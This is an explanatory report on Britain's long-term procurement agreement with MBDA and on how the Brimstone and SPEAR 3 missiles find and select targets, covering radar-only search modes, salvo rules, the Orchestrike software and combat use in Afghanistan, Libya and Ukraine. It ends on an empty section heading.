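# Brimstone and SPEAR 3: Britain's missile agreement with MBDA and the question of autonomous targeting

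## The agreement between the Ministry of Defence and MBDA

Brimstone and SPEAR 3 are air-launched guided missiles that the European company MBDA makes for the United Kingdom. The Royal Air Force uses Brimstone against vehicles and small boats. SPEAR 3, which has not yet entered service, is a miniature cruise missile with a range of over 100 kilometres. MBDA designed it for the F-35B, the fighter that flies from Britain's aircraft carriers. Brimstone features in the debate about autonomous weapons because, in one mode, it can search an area by radar and select a target that no person has designated. How far Britain can shape, price or replace such missiles depends on an unusual long-term agreement with MBDA.

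The Ministry of Defence (MoD) calls missiles of this kind complex weapons, meaning munitions that rely on sensors and onboard guidance. The seeker is the sensor and associated processing in the missile's nose that find and follow a target. In semi-active laser guidance, a person or aircraft points a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its operator after launch.

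The buyer is Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement arm, with headquarters near Bristol. It had 11,777 civilian and military staff in the year to March 2026 and spent £13.257bn on equipment and support, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The seller is MBDA, which Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo jointly own. It employs more than 5,500 people at Stevenage, Bolton and Bristol, and its missiles arm all three British services. Aircraft carry Brimstone, Storm Shadow, Meteor and ASRAAM, while the army and navy use the CAMM family.

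### From the 2010 agreement to PMA2

The arrangement grew out of Team Complex Weapons. In June 2006, MBDA, QinetiQ, Roxel and Thales UK signed a baseline agreement to work with the ministry on future weapons, share risk and decide early which purchases made sense (SLDinfo, 2015). The interim Portfolio Management Agreement, between the ministry and MBDA alone, followed in 2010. In a statement published by Shephard at the time, MBDA valued the portfolio at "potentially" up to £4bn over ten years, but the contract it had signed was worth £330m.

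That opening package paid for Fire Shadow, a loitering munition for the Army, and for an early stage of SPEAR Capability 2 for RAF jets. SPEAR stands for Selective Precision Effects At Range, and Brimstone came to fill the Capability 2 requirement. The same contract funded further assessment of SPEAR Capability 3 for the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, so both SPEAR programmes have been part of the agreement from the start.

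MBDA forecast that the portfolio approach would bring the ministry £1.2bn of efficiencies over the decade. The company described the figure on its website, as quoted by SLDinfo, as "independently evaluated" without naming the evaluator. The saving would be 30 per cent of a £4bn portfolio, or 23 per cent of the original cost if the £4bn is what remained after the saving.

By 2024 the claimed savings had grown to around £2.6bn over fourteen years. Scott (2024), in *Farnborough 2024*, attributes that number to the ministry and MBDA. The saving is the difference between what the ministry paid and what it thinks it would have paid under separate contracts, so one of the two figures is an estimate. DE&S announced the total without giving that estimate. The total is best read as the two parties' own assessment of their agreement.

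John Healey, the newly appointed Defence Secretary, announced the renewal, PMA2, at the Farnborough air show on 22 July 2024. Defence Equipment & Support's *Battle-winning complex weapons for UK Armed Forces secured for another decade* describes £6.5bn of planned investment over ten years, or £650m a year, about 5 per cent of DE&S's current annual spending. MBDA had already invested more than £550m in its British operations, including a new factory in Bolton, and PMA2 is to bring another £500m. According to Scott, the agreement also introduces improved commercial terms, quicker procurement and "always-on" manufacturing, which means keeping production lines ready for a surge in demand. Britain had by then been giving missiles to Ukraine for two years, and the ministry presented the deal partly as a matter of resilience.

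### What the ministry gains and gives up

In an ordinary competition, the ministry writes a requirement for one missile, invites bids and signs a contract with the winner. The threat of losing holds the price down. After signing, though, the winner has little reason to disclose its costs, and the losers may break up their design teams, which matters in a country that orders a new missile only every few years. Under the portfolio agreement, the ministry has chosen its supplier in advance. It plans a set of missiles with MBDA, using what the company called "an open exchange of information", and in principle it can slow one project and speed up another without a new negotiation. MBDA gets a predictable flow of work, which it can use to justify building a factory.

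*Future Portfolio Assessment Phase* (2022), a Ministry of Defence procurement notice, gives the ministry's reasons for dealing only with MBDA. The notice covers only an eighteen-month, £5.23m contract to study new ways of developing, making and supporting MBDA's missiles. It is not the legal basis of PMA2, but the same reasoning applies to that agreement. The ministry argued that Britain's essential security interests require it to keep a sovereign industrial base for complex weapons. Article 346 of the EU's founding treaty allows a state to set aside procurement rules on such grounds, and it still applied because the ministry had launched the purchase before the end of 2020. The ministry stated that only MBDA UK, its "predominant supplier of heavyweight Complex Weapons", had the necessary designs, know-how and factories.

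The claim about MBDA's unique position is hard to dispute, but the ministry helped to make it true. Twelve years of portfolio buying had concentrated the designs and production lines in one company, and each renewal strengthens the case for the next. The word "sovereign" also needs qualifying, because Britain and France began dividing MBDA's specialist engineering between them under a 2015 agreement. According to SLDinfo, weapon controllers and test equipment went to French centres, and datalinks and actuators to British ones.

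The ministry loses the evidence that a rival bid would supply. Britain has a partial substitute in the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), which supports a statutory framework for pricing contracts let without competition. The SSRO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* records that the framework was under review that year. Such rules can be used to check whether a supplier's costs and profit are reasonable, but not to establish what another firm with a different design would have charged.

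Other firms can do at least some of the work. SLDinfo named Raytheon as a company left outside the 2006 arrangement. Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Raytheon's British arm offered the RAF a weapon called Red Kite, built on the airframe of the American StormBreaker glide bomb, as an affordable way to fill stockpiles. A portfolio agreement does not forbid the ministry to buy such a weapon, but it means that Raytheon competes with a partner whose engineers and production lines the ministry has already undertaken to sustain.

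NAO (2025), an overview of the ministry by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has sections on major programmes and on the F-35, but none on the agreement with MBDA. In his foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, the Defence Secretary wrote that 47 of the 49 major projects his government inherited were late or over budget. He had a political interest in criticising his predecessors' record. But if nearly everything the ministry buys runs late, a missile's delay is weak evidence against buying missiles through this agreement.

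### Who runs the agreement now

The Complex Weapons Team at DE&S negotiated PMA2. DE&S has since become part of the National Armaments Director Group, a new body that brings together the ministry's work on science, acquisition, exports and support. It joined on 1 April 2025, and the integration was complete on 1 April 2026. Rupert Pearce has been the permanent National Armaments Director since October 2025. DE&S remains an executive agency for now, so it sits inside the ministry but has its own accounts and some freedom over staff and management. Its longer-term status is under review.

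The transfer of the budget may matter more than the reorganisation itself. Until 2026 the Army, Navy and RAF held most of the equipment budget, and DE&S spent it on their behalf. From the financial year 2026-27 that budget passes to the new group. One attraction of a portfolio is that money can be moved from one missile to another. This should now need less bargaining between the services, though it is too early to tell.

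### Brimstone 3

Janes describes the two contracts that began the current upgrade of Brimstone. In March 2018 the ministry awarded MBDA £400m to replace ageing components in Brimstone 2. The resulting missile, Brimstone 3A, keeps the earlier airframe, seeker, rocket motor and warhead. It has new motion sensors, a better autopilot and a battery that allows engagements to last 30 per cent longer, and its maximum range is more than a fifth greater. A £197m contract for new software, Brimstone 3B, followed in April 2020. The ministry did not formally announce that contract, which became public through an equipment plan published the following January.

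The government tracks large projects through the Government Major Projects Portfolio, which rates each one Green, Amber or Red for how likely it is to deliver on time and to cost. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Government Major Projects Portfolio Data March 2024* (2025) lists Brimstone 3 as Amber, up from Red a year earlier. The official responsible for the project gave the rating, and an independent review endorsed it. The ministry explained that both it and industry were short of qualified people. It also listed weak management information and "partnering culture" among the continuing problems, although openness between partners had been the arrangement's selling point in 2010.

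The same data omit the costs of Brimstone 3 and SPEAR 3, which the ministry withholds as commercially confidential. It withholds the cost of Martlet, a Thales missile, for the same reason, so the secrecy is not limited to MBDA. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the claimed savings with what these programmes cost.

Integration has since gone better on Protector than on the other aircraft. Protector is the RAF's version of the MQ-9B, a remotely piloted aircraft made by the American company General Atomics. D'Urso (2026) reports in *GA-ASI and MBDA Partner to Integrate SPEAR on MQ-9B and Gambit 6* that Protector had completed its weapon qualification tests with Brimstone 3 and the Paveway IV guided bomb by July 2026. In October the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the operational clearances were in place. Allison (2026) quotes his answer in *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on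 Protector drone*.

Brimstone 3 was due to be integrated on the Typhoon fighter by November 2026, but this has been delayed until 2027. Libertad Digital's *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (2026) attributes the delay to MBDA in its headline, but quotes the minister, Pollard, as saying that a change in operational priorities had moved the effort from Typhoon to Protector. By his account, the ministry chose the delay. The staff shortage recorded in 2024 may have helped force that choice, since a fully staffed programme might have managed both aircraft at once, but Pollard did not say so.

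### SPEAR 3

SPEAR 3 is in a worse position, for more complicated reasons. It was due to enter service in 2025. Chuter (2021) reported in *British, Italian F-35s to get new missile types* that new funding that year had started its integration on the F-35, along with that of the Meteor air-to-air missile. Before a modern fighter can use a missile, the aircraft's software has to recognise it, pass it target data and release it safely. For SPEAR 3, that work depends on Block 4, a large upgrade of the F-35 that has itself run late. The American manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the F-35 Joint Program Office control the upgrade, not Britain or MBDA.

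Development of the missile is ahead of its integration with the F-35B. A Typhoon test-fired it over a Swedish range in 2024. An F-35B first carried it in flight in early 2026, when a Royal Navy test pilot flew from Patuxent River in Maryland with four of the missiles aboard. Breaking Defense's *F-35B conducts flight test with British SPEAR mini-cruise missile* (2026) notes that the flight, which MBDA announced in May, came four years later than planned. Trials of jettisoning the missile and of its link with the aircraft's mission systems were still to come. MBDA was nonetheless launching low-rate production by July, according to Aviation Week's *MBDA Advances Spear Missile Into Production*.

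Official statements conflict on when the F-35B will be able to use the missile. UK Defence Journal (2026) traces several of the changes, and Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, carries the minister's most recent answer in *Cruise Missiles* (2026).

| Date given | Status of the date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Original date for entry into service | UK Defence Journal |
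| Last quarter of 2028 | Target before the ministry began to reset the schedule | UK Defence Journal |
| 31 December 2030 | End of the whole project, in data for March 2024 | Ministry of Defence |
| Early 2030s | Draft timeline of May 2025, held with low confidence | UK Defence Journal |
| Financial year 2028-29 | Target for first fielding, given in April 2026 | Parallel Parliament |

UK Defence Journal points out that the newest date may only restate the target from before the slip, although it looks like an improvement of several years. Pollard added that upgrades would follow across the life of the programme. The dates would be consistent if a basic version arrived in 2028-29 and the fuller capability in the early 2030s, although he did not say this. The ministry's review note, which would fix the schedule, was due by the end of 2025. In late April 2026 it was with the approving authority.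 Until SPEAR 3 arrives, the F-35B's only weapon for attacking targets on the ground is the Paveway IV, a guided bomb. To use it, the pilot must fly much closer to the air defences that SPEAR 3 is supposed to strike from a distance.

The published record does not show how many months of the delay each party caused, but it suggests that MBDA was only partly responsible. The main obstacle named for the missed 2025 date is the F-35 software, which is outside the agreement. The ministry was itself responsible for the late review note. MBDA still bears some of the blame, because SPEAR 3 was rated Red for a second year in March 2024, and the ministry cited "compounded delays and issues" and shortages of qualified staff in both industry and defence. Breaking Defense also mentions early technical troubles without saying whose they were. A different supplier would have faced the same wait for F-35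 software. Competition might have helped with staffing and management, which the portfolio agreement was supposed to handle well but was not handling well in 2024.

Those ratings are now old. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which oversees the government's major projects, stresses in its annual report, NISTA (2026), that a Red rating is a snapshot and does not mean a project will fail. It also cut the central portfolio from 189 projects to about 80 in April 2026 and left departments to manage the rest. Any missile programme removed from the portfolio would lose one of the few sources of outside scrutiny available under a single-supplier agreement.

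MBDA is also looking for aircraft beyond the F-35 to carry SPEAR. At Farnborough in July 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with General Atomics to fit the missile to the MQ-9B and to Gambit 6, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to operate with considerable autonomy. The memorandum is a statement of intent and does not oblige any armed service to buy anything. But it suggests that SPEAR may be launched from aircraft with no one on board, which would make it harder to put aside the question of which decisions are left to the missile after release.

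## How Brimstone and SPEAR 3 find and select targets

Brimstone relies most on its own software in radar-only mode, when no laser marks the target. People set limits before launch, and the missile selects a vehicle within those limits. SPEAR 3 has similar sensors but flies much farther, and it adds a radio link meant to let an operator change the target or stop the attack.

### One radar-only attack, from planning to impact

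The fullest public account of this mode is *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), by an officer who was then weapons leader of an RAF squadron. It lists five settings that the missile needs before launch, all chosen by people: the target's expected position, the distances at which searching starts and stops, a self-destruct distance and a type of attack. The slides describe manual entry of these settings as a future feature, so in 2006 mission planners or the aircraft's own systems probably supplied them.

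The settings define the search area, the ground within which the missile may look for and accept targets. They include no information about who else is there, so whoever draws the area has to judge whether it also contains civilians or friendly troops.

The crew sometimes see the target before they launch a radar-guided missile. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the original Brimstone has a direct mode, in which the pilot designates a target with the aircraft's targeting system before release. In the indirect mode, the target is beyond the pilot's line of sight, and the missile searches a "kill box" for vehicles. The steps below describe an indirect attack.

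The crew makes its last decision when it releases the missile. The rocket motor takes the missile past the speed of sound about three seconds after ignition. *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005), a Cranfield University lecture, describes how the missile dives to roughly 300 metres with its radar on from the start so that it can follow the contours of the ground. At this stage the missile steers itself but is not yet allowed to accept a target. *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (Marsh, 2014) quotes an RAF guide explaining that delaying the start of the search lets the missile pass safely over friendly forces.

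Once the missile passes the start point, its radar sweeps the ground ahead and to each side. The software compares what the radar detects with a target signature, a stored pattern of radar features. According to the RAF guide, it rejects cars, buses and buildings and keeps searching until it finds a match. In 2006 the intended targets were tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air defence vehicles. People chose the types of vehicle to target long before the flight, but the software determines whether a particular object matches, and therefore which vehicle the missile attacks, and no one checks the result.

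The missile then tracks the vehicle and dives. Alabaster and Lewis list "aim point selection" among the seeker's functions, so the missile also selects which part of the vehicle to hit. If it finds no match, it destroys itself at the distance people set.

*Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the British defence research company QinetiQ, distinguishes a weapon that engages a valid target from one that engages the nominated target. In an indirect radar-only attack, Brimstone engages a valid target. The crew can intend to destroy a tank in a certain area, but they delegate the choice of which tank to the missile.

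### Why the radar works at 94 GHz

Brimstone's seeker uses millimetre-wave radar, whose wavelength is a few millimetres. A radar with a narrower beam can better separate one object from another, and beam width depends on the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. The missile is 180 mm in diameter, according to MBDA's *BRIMSTONE* (2023), which leaves little room for an antenna, so a short wavelength is the practical way to get a narrow beam.

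Radio waves travel at 300 million metres a second, so at 94 GHz, or 94 billion cycles a second, their wavelength is about 3.2 mm. If the antenna is 16 cm wide, which is a guess from the missile's diameter, the beam spreads by roughly 3.2/160, or 0.02 radians. That is about 1.1 degrees, which makes the beam about 40 metres across at a distance of 2 km. At 10 GHz, a common frequency for aircraft radars, the same antenna's beam would be more than 370 metres across at that distance.

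Even a 40-metre beam can cover several parked vehicles, so the radar also has to separate objects by their distance from the missile. Alabaster and Lewis list pulse compression, a standard technique for doing this, among the seeker's features. The resulting image is detailed enough for software to compare with stored signatures.

Rain and fog weaken the short-wavelength signal faster than they weaken conventional radar, according to the trade site Army Technology. Recognizing targets also becomes harder. Alabaster and Lewis explain that at higher frequencies a vehicle's radar signature depends more on small structural details and the angle of view, so the same tank's signature can change from one pass to the next.

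Alabaster and Lewis estimate that the seeker can detect a tank at about 2 km. The missile would cover that distance in 4.4 seconds at an assumed speed of 450 metres a second, about a third faster than sound, or in just under six seconds at the speed of sound. To intervene, a person would have to receive the radar image, recognise the vehicle in it and send a command within that time.

The published descriptions of Brimstone do not include a way to send the missile commands in flight. Mulholland listed a data link as a possible future improvement, and MBDA's 2023 data sheet still does not mention one. In radar-only mode, people therefore control the attack almost entirely through the settings and the decision to fire. A data link could let the crew call off an attack earlier in the flight, for example if a bus convoy drove into the area, but would hardly help them check the missile's choice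 of vehicle.

### The three modes

MBDA's data sheet describes three modes. The first uses only semi-active laser guidance, for stationary targets that reflect little radar. The second combines laser and radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. MBDA calls the third "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement". The data sheet does not name the sensor used in this mode, but without a laser the missile has to rely on its radar.

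The original 2005 missile had only the radar. The RAF added the laser in 2008 because its rules in Afghanistan required a person to follow each attack until impact. In laser-only mode, someone has to keep the beam on the target throughout, and can move the beam away if a civilian appears.

In the combined mode, a person marks one vehicle with the laser, and the radar can take over the tracking when the beam is hard to hold on it. CSIS reports that in an October 2013 test, a Brimstone 2 acquired a vehicle moving at 70 mph by laser and then switched to radar for the final approach. The radar was following a vehicle that a person had chosen, a much narrower task than searching an area for anything that matches.

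According to *Next steps for BRIMSTONE 3, SPEAR 3 and SEA VENOM* (Molinelli, 2025), the Brimstone 3 software combines the tactics and modes developed for earlier versions, so one stock of missiles can serve jets, drones and ground launchers.

### How missiles in a salvo divide up targets

An aircraft can fire several Brimstones at a group of vehicles, as the RAF did against a convoy in Libya in 2011. If every missile attacked the first match it found, most could hit the same vehicle. Mulholland's account suggests the missiles avoid this by following rules fixed before launch. Some press accounts say the missiles communicate in flight instead, but Mulholland's is closer to the source.

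He describes two ways of dividing the targets. Against a column, the crew fire three or six missiles down the same line, and each attacks a different vehicle. The order of release determines whether a missile attacks the first valid target, the second, or a later one. Against vehicles spread over an area, the crew can fire between three and twelve missiles, and each works out its own search area from the target position and its place in the salvo. Neither method requires the missiles to communicate with each other, and they had no data link to do so.

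Army Technology also describes numbered targets, and adds that onboard software makes two missiles less likely to hit the same vehicle. This fits preset rules, which would reduce double hits but not prevent them all. If one missile fails to detect the second vehicle in a column and the next missile does detect it, their counts will differ and both may attack the third. Preset rules are therefore the better-supported explanation for the 2006 version. Later software could have changed the method, but MBDA's data sheet doesn't indicate that it did.

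### Signature matching and machine learning

No published source on Brimstone shows that its seeker uses machine learning. Britton and colleagues wrote in 2005 that essentially all target-acquisition algorithms compare the seeker's measurements with values defined before the weapon's deployment, usually by its developers during design. They were discussing seekers in general and did not name Brimstone, but the RAF guide's reference to a known signature in the missile's memory fits their description.

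Signature matching and machine learning can overlap. Alabaster and Lewis refer to the "training data" that radar recognition needs, meaning example measurements of vehicles from many angles. Engineers could have derived Brimstone's signatures from such data with statistical methods that would now count as machine learning. The contents of the Brimstone 3 software are secret. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that the missile applies criteria that people fixed before the flight, and nothing suggests that it revises them in the air.

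### What the trials measured

The RAF's 2005 evaluation is the best published test of radar guidance. Mulholland reports that 21 of the 22 missiles fired hit their targets. The trials covered every type of attack, stationary and moving targets, and single missiles and salvos. Brimstone did not yet have laser guidance, so all 22 shots relied on radar. Mulholland does not say how many were fired in salvos or how many were indirect attacks, so no separate hit rate for radar-only salvos is available.

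Twenty-one hits from 22 shots is 95 per cent, but with so few shots the true rate could plausibly be as low as 77 per cent (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The more serious limit is that a hit count does not measure how often the missiles would strike something other than a target. To measure that, the testers would have had to place cars, lorries and buses in the search area and report how many the missiles accepted. Mulholland's slides do not mention any such vehicles.

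In May 2013 MBDA fired three naval Brimstone missiles at three small boats, one of them moving, and hit all three. This result is harder to interpret than earlier ones because CSIS does not say whether laser or radar guided the missiles.

Alabaster and Lewis reported in 2005 that radar recognition systems regularly classified 80 to 95 per cent of targets correctly in favourable test conditions, but did little better than chance on realistic battlefields, where vehicles overlap, stand partly hidden or carry extra equipment. These figures describe radar recognition in general, not Brimstone, and the field has had two decades to improve, but they show why a good result on a test range may not carry over to a battlefield.

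### A hypothetical error rate

Even an accurate seeker can make many mistakes in some search areas. The table gives the expected results in four imaginary areas for a hypothetical seeker that accepts 90 per cent of the tanks it examines and 2 per cent of other vehicles.

| Vehicles in the search area | Tanks accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Share of accepted targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
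| 10 tanks, 10 others | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 tanks, 90 others | 9 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1 tank, 90 others | 0.9 | 1.8 | 67% |
| No tanks, 90 others | 0 | 1.8 | 100% |

The seeker is the same in every row. The error rate changes because each civilian vehicle is another chance for a mistake, and the number of tanks limits how many correct identifications are possible. In the last row, the column of tanks has driven away since the crew received their information. On these figures, a missile searching among the 90 remaining vehicles would more likely than not find something to attack.

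Any account of how well such a missile distinguishes targets from other objects must therefore describe where it is searching. Finding an armoured column in open desert is a very different task for the software from finding a few tanks on a busy road. The people who draw the search area choose between these situations, and they need good enough information to know which one they are choosing.

### SPEAR 3's sensors and data link

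SPEAR 3 has the same 180 mm diameter as Brimstone but weighs up to twice as much and uses a small turbojet engine instead of a rocket motor. The Aviationist (2026) puts its range above 140 km, while the government's figure is over 100 km. It is slower than Brimstone. At 270 metres a second, a plausible speed for a missile that flies just below the speed of sound, it would fly 100 km in a little over six minutes. A lorry driving at 40 km/h would cover four kilometres in that time.

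The missile therefore needs a way to find a target that has moved. Barton (2026) writes in *MBDA's Spear starting low-rate production in 2026* that it uses satellite and inertial navigation for most of the flight, then a seeker that combines millimetre-wave radar with semi-active laser guidance. TWZ's *UK's New SPEAR 3 Mini Cruise Missile Succeeds In First End-To-End Test* also lists an infrared sensor. This is probably a mistake, since Molinelli and Janes, like Barton, describe only radar and laser.

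SPEAR 3 differs from Brimstone most in its two-way data link. MBDA's *SPEAR* (2023) advertises the link as a way to update the mission in flight, give the missile a new target or abort the attack. An operator who learned that the target had moved, or that civilians had arrived, would have minutes to act.

How much control the link provides depends on how the crew use it. MBDA also offers SPEAR in a fire-and-forget mode, and does not claim in its data sheet that the operator sees the seeker's radar image. Without that image, a pilot could use other information to decide to cancel an attack, but could not check which vehicle the missile had selected.

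### What SPEAR 3 has done in tests

SPEAR 3's first guided firing took place in Sweden in 2024. DE&S's *SPEAR missile bound for F-35B achieves firing milestone* reports that the missile flew through waypoints that people had set, mapped the target area with its radar and used the radar image to engage the target. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cruise missile of the future completes firing* adds that this was the first shot at a target and that the missile carried a telemetry unit, which transmits test data, in place of a warhead. A 2016 trial had tested only the airframe, navigation and engine. MBDA told TWZ that the prototype used then could not select or engage a target.

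The 2024 target was a disused tank. None of these accounts mentions other vehicles nearby that the missile had to reject, or a change of target by data link. The firing therefore demonstrated navigation and a radar-guided attack, but not discrimination or control by an operator. More firings followed in summer 2025, but the minister did not say which functions they tested in the answer published by Parallel Parliament. The F-35B flight of January 2026 provides no evidence of discrimination or operator control, because the aircraft carried inert rounds to record data, as the American military news service DVIDS explains, and did not release them.

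### Orchestrike and co-operating missiles

MBDA also plans to let SPEAR missiles exchange information with one another, which Brimstone's preset salvo rules do not require. It unveiled the software, Orchestrike, in Paris in June 2023. Scott (2024) reports in *MBDA advances AI-based Orchestrike for SPEAR missile family* that a new link between the missiles would let them reallocate targets during flight, coordinate their arrival and re-route around air defences. For instance, if the defenders shot down the missile assigned to an important radar, another could attack the radar instead.

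In *MBDA Orchestrike to take network-enabled weapons 'to next level'*, an MBDA executive told Jennings (2023) that the company uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. He was describing how the missiles co-ordinate, so his remark is not evidence that the seeker recognises vehicles in this way.

MBDA says that a person remains in control, but its descriptions allow for different arrangements. The executive spoke of a "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. In its 2024 announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA also promises that the missiles will operate only "within the boundaries of operator input". That would be true even if the pilot only approved a list of targets and the missiles divided it among themselves. Naval News' *MBDA Orchestrike* describes more autonomous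 missiles, which reorder their own priorities when they detect new high-value targets in flight.

An MBDA spokesperson said that missiles could switch targets until about 20 seconds before impact (Hill 2024, *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile*). A pilot with a clear picture of the situation and nothing else to do could approve one change in that time, but a pilot managing eight missiles while avoiding air defences probably could not.

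Published demonstrations of Orchestrike have so far taken place in simulators. According to a September 2025 social media post reproduced by The Aviationist, a written ministerial answer confirmed the software for SPEAR 3. The post does not say when the software will be introduced or whether a pilot will have to approve each change of target.

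## Combat use in Afghanistan, Libya and Ukraine

In almost every RAF attack whose method is public, a person chose the target and Brimstone followed a laser to it. The documented exception is a salvo over Libya in September 2011. Ukraine may have fired far more missiles in radar-only mode since 2022, but the evidence is mostly photographs and short videos, which show little of what the crews decided.

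### Why the RAF added a laser for Afghanistan

The RAF wanted Brimstone for a war against the Warsaw Pact. Its planners expected to face far more tanks than they had aircraft, so each crew would have to survive several sorties. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, Brimstone won the 1996 contract mainly because it let aircraft attack from a distance and turn away at once. A war with a clear front line also suited a missile that chose its own targets. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) states that a crew could fire it in the general direction of the enemy and rely on it to find tanks.

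When Brimstone entered service in March 2005, Britain was fighting insurgents who moved among civilians. The rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use their weapons, required a person to watch each attack until impact. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that this was because, on radar, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents.

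That comparison and the RAF guide's assurance that Brimstone rejects cars and buses can both be true. A missile searching for tanks can reject both buses and pickups. In Afghanistan, however, the target might be a pickup, and a missile set to accept pickups might also accept buses. Better recognition software would have been of limited help, because a vehicle's radar signature does not show who is inside. The crew also could not intervene after launching the radar-only missile, so watching more closely would not have let them comply with the rules.

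Think Defence records that the manufacturer proposed a laser-guided version in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. In 2007 the ministry issued an urgent operational requirement, a fast-track purchase for forces already in combat, and signed the development contract that August. Developing the new version cost about £10m, compared with £370m for the original missile. Converting each existing missile cost between £35,000 and £45,000 and took six to nine months.

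The resulting Dual Mode Brimstone first flew on an operational sortie over Iraq on 18 December 2008. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009, which may mean the first firing. The missile kept its radar, and crews could select the guidance mode from the cockpit. With laser guidance, the person watching, rather than the missile, had to tell a bus from a pickup and could still get it wrong.

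The ministry has not published the rules. Marsh gives the same account of them, but he cites Defense Media Network, so his account is not independent confirmation. The ministry's description of what crews did is better evidence. In September 2011 it stated that earlier combat shots in Afghanistan and Libya had been single laser-guided missiles. On that evidence, people selected the targets in Afghanistan.

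### Iraq and Syria

The same practice continued in at least the early years of the campaign against Islamic State. Unmanned Systems Technology reported in 2016 that the rules required crews to identify the target visually and lock on to it before launch. A missile that searches for a target after launch cannot meet the lock-on requirement. The magazine concluded that an operator controlled each attack from target selection to impact.

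That conclusion is inferred from the rules, not from a review of individual strikes. The RAF fired 230 Brimstones over Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and mid-September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer quoted by Think Defence, and the answer does not break the total down by guidance mode. However, no public account describes a radar-only attack there, and the rules as reported would have forbidden one.

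### The Libyan salvo

The ministry announced the first combat use of radar-guided salvo firing in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, published on 16 September 2011. Tornado jets had attacked at dawn the day before, flying from southern Italy to Sebha, in the Libyan desert, after reports that Muammar Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. NATO had located what the ministry called a "large concentration" of armoured vehicles, and the crews fired "some two-dozen" missiles at it. They saw seven or eight vehicles on fire.

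Marsh cites this announcement for the claim, common in the debate on autonomous weapons, that 24 missiles destroyed seven or eight vehicles in a convoy. The ministry gave no exact number and did not mention a convoy. Think Defence counts 22 missiles from two aircraft, including a single salvo of 12. The convoy matters more than the difference of two missiles, because vehicles in a column on a desert road are easier to distinguish from civilian traffic than vehicles parked in and around a town. The ministry did not say which of these the missiles were fired at.

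NATO found the group of vehicles and the crews decided to attack it, but the missiles had a part in selecting individual targets. One aircraft fired a dozen missiles in a single salvo, so its crew almost certainly did not assign a vehicle to each. The ministry said that the radar guided each missile to a separate target, which fits the preset rules for dividing a group among the missiles. It did not say whether the crews could see the vehicles when they fired.

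Seven burning vehicles for 24 missiles is a ratio of 29 per cent, and eight for 22 is 36 per cent, but neither figure is a hit rate. The ministry was still assessing the damage and thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged other vehicles without setting them alight. Some missiles may have hit the same vehicle, and others may have found no target and destroyed themselves. The ministry also did not say how many vehicles were there. If there were eight, the salvo destroyed them all and most of the missiles were surplus, but if there were thirty, most of the vehicles may have escaped.

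The ratio also does not show whether any strikes were mistakes, because the ministry did not say which other vehicles were in the search area or whether anyone inspected the wrecks.

The salvo was unusual even within the Libyan campaign. The ministry reported in *RAF strikes more targets in Sirte* that, on another occasion, a Tornado patrol identified one tank near Bani Walid and destroyed it with a Brimstone. In July a single laser-capable missile had destroyed a tank sheltering in an alleyway without damaging the surrounding buildings. Crews therefore had a method that let them choose the target themselves, but they used a different one at Sebha.

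The ministry attributed the choice of weapon at Sebha to the size of the target, but a shortage of dual-mode missiles may also have played a part. A RAND study quoted by Think Defence found that the RAF's stock of them fell to single figures at one point in the campaign, while the older radar-only missiles had not yet been used in combat. No official account connects the shortage to the choice.

### What Britain sent to Ukraine

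Before the invasion of February 2022, Britain had agreed to sell Ukraine patrol boats armed with a naval version of Brimstone. The boats had not arrived by 25 April, when the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, described the agreement to MPs and said that any Brimstones Britain provided would come from existing stock and be for use on land (Parallel Parliament, *Ukraine Update Debate*, 2022). The next day James Heappey, the armed forces minister, confirmed that Britain would deliver them within weeks and told the Commons that Ukraine had asked for longer-range missiles to attack ground targets (Heappey, *Ukraine*, 2022).

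The first evidence from the battlefield appeared on 6 May. The Armourer's Bench, a website on weapons and their history, traces later images that showed the tail of one missile, fragments of another and a third that was intact, with parts dated between 2001 and 2004. On 12 May a video showed three missiles launching from what looked like a commercial van, with an aircraft launch rail apparently fitted inside. The launch may have been a training exercise, according to The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine*.

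Brimstone 2, which has both radar and laser guidance, followed later in the year. An October video from the British forces' broadcaster showed a crate labelled as holding the dual-mode missile, and the ministry confirmed the transfer in November. Ukrinform's *Ukraine Army receives Brimstone 2 missiles from United Kingdom* reports that Ukraine's General Staff also acknowledged it.

Ukraine has also launched the missiles from the sea. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a database in which specialists identify weapons from photographs, reports that all of Ukraine's launches as of May 2024 had been from ground or sea platforms. Think Defence reports that a written answer in July 2022 confirmed the supply of the naval version. Neither source identifies the vessels or describes an attack.

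In February 2024, *Defence Secretary oral statement for the second anniversary* (Shapps, 2024) announced 200 more Brimstone missiles for Ukraine. The government said this brought deliveries above 1,300, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *British govt to allocate $310 mln for ammunition to Ukraine*. John Healey promised another 90 after he took office that July. The government has not published a breakdown by version.

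### Whether the first missiles had lasers

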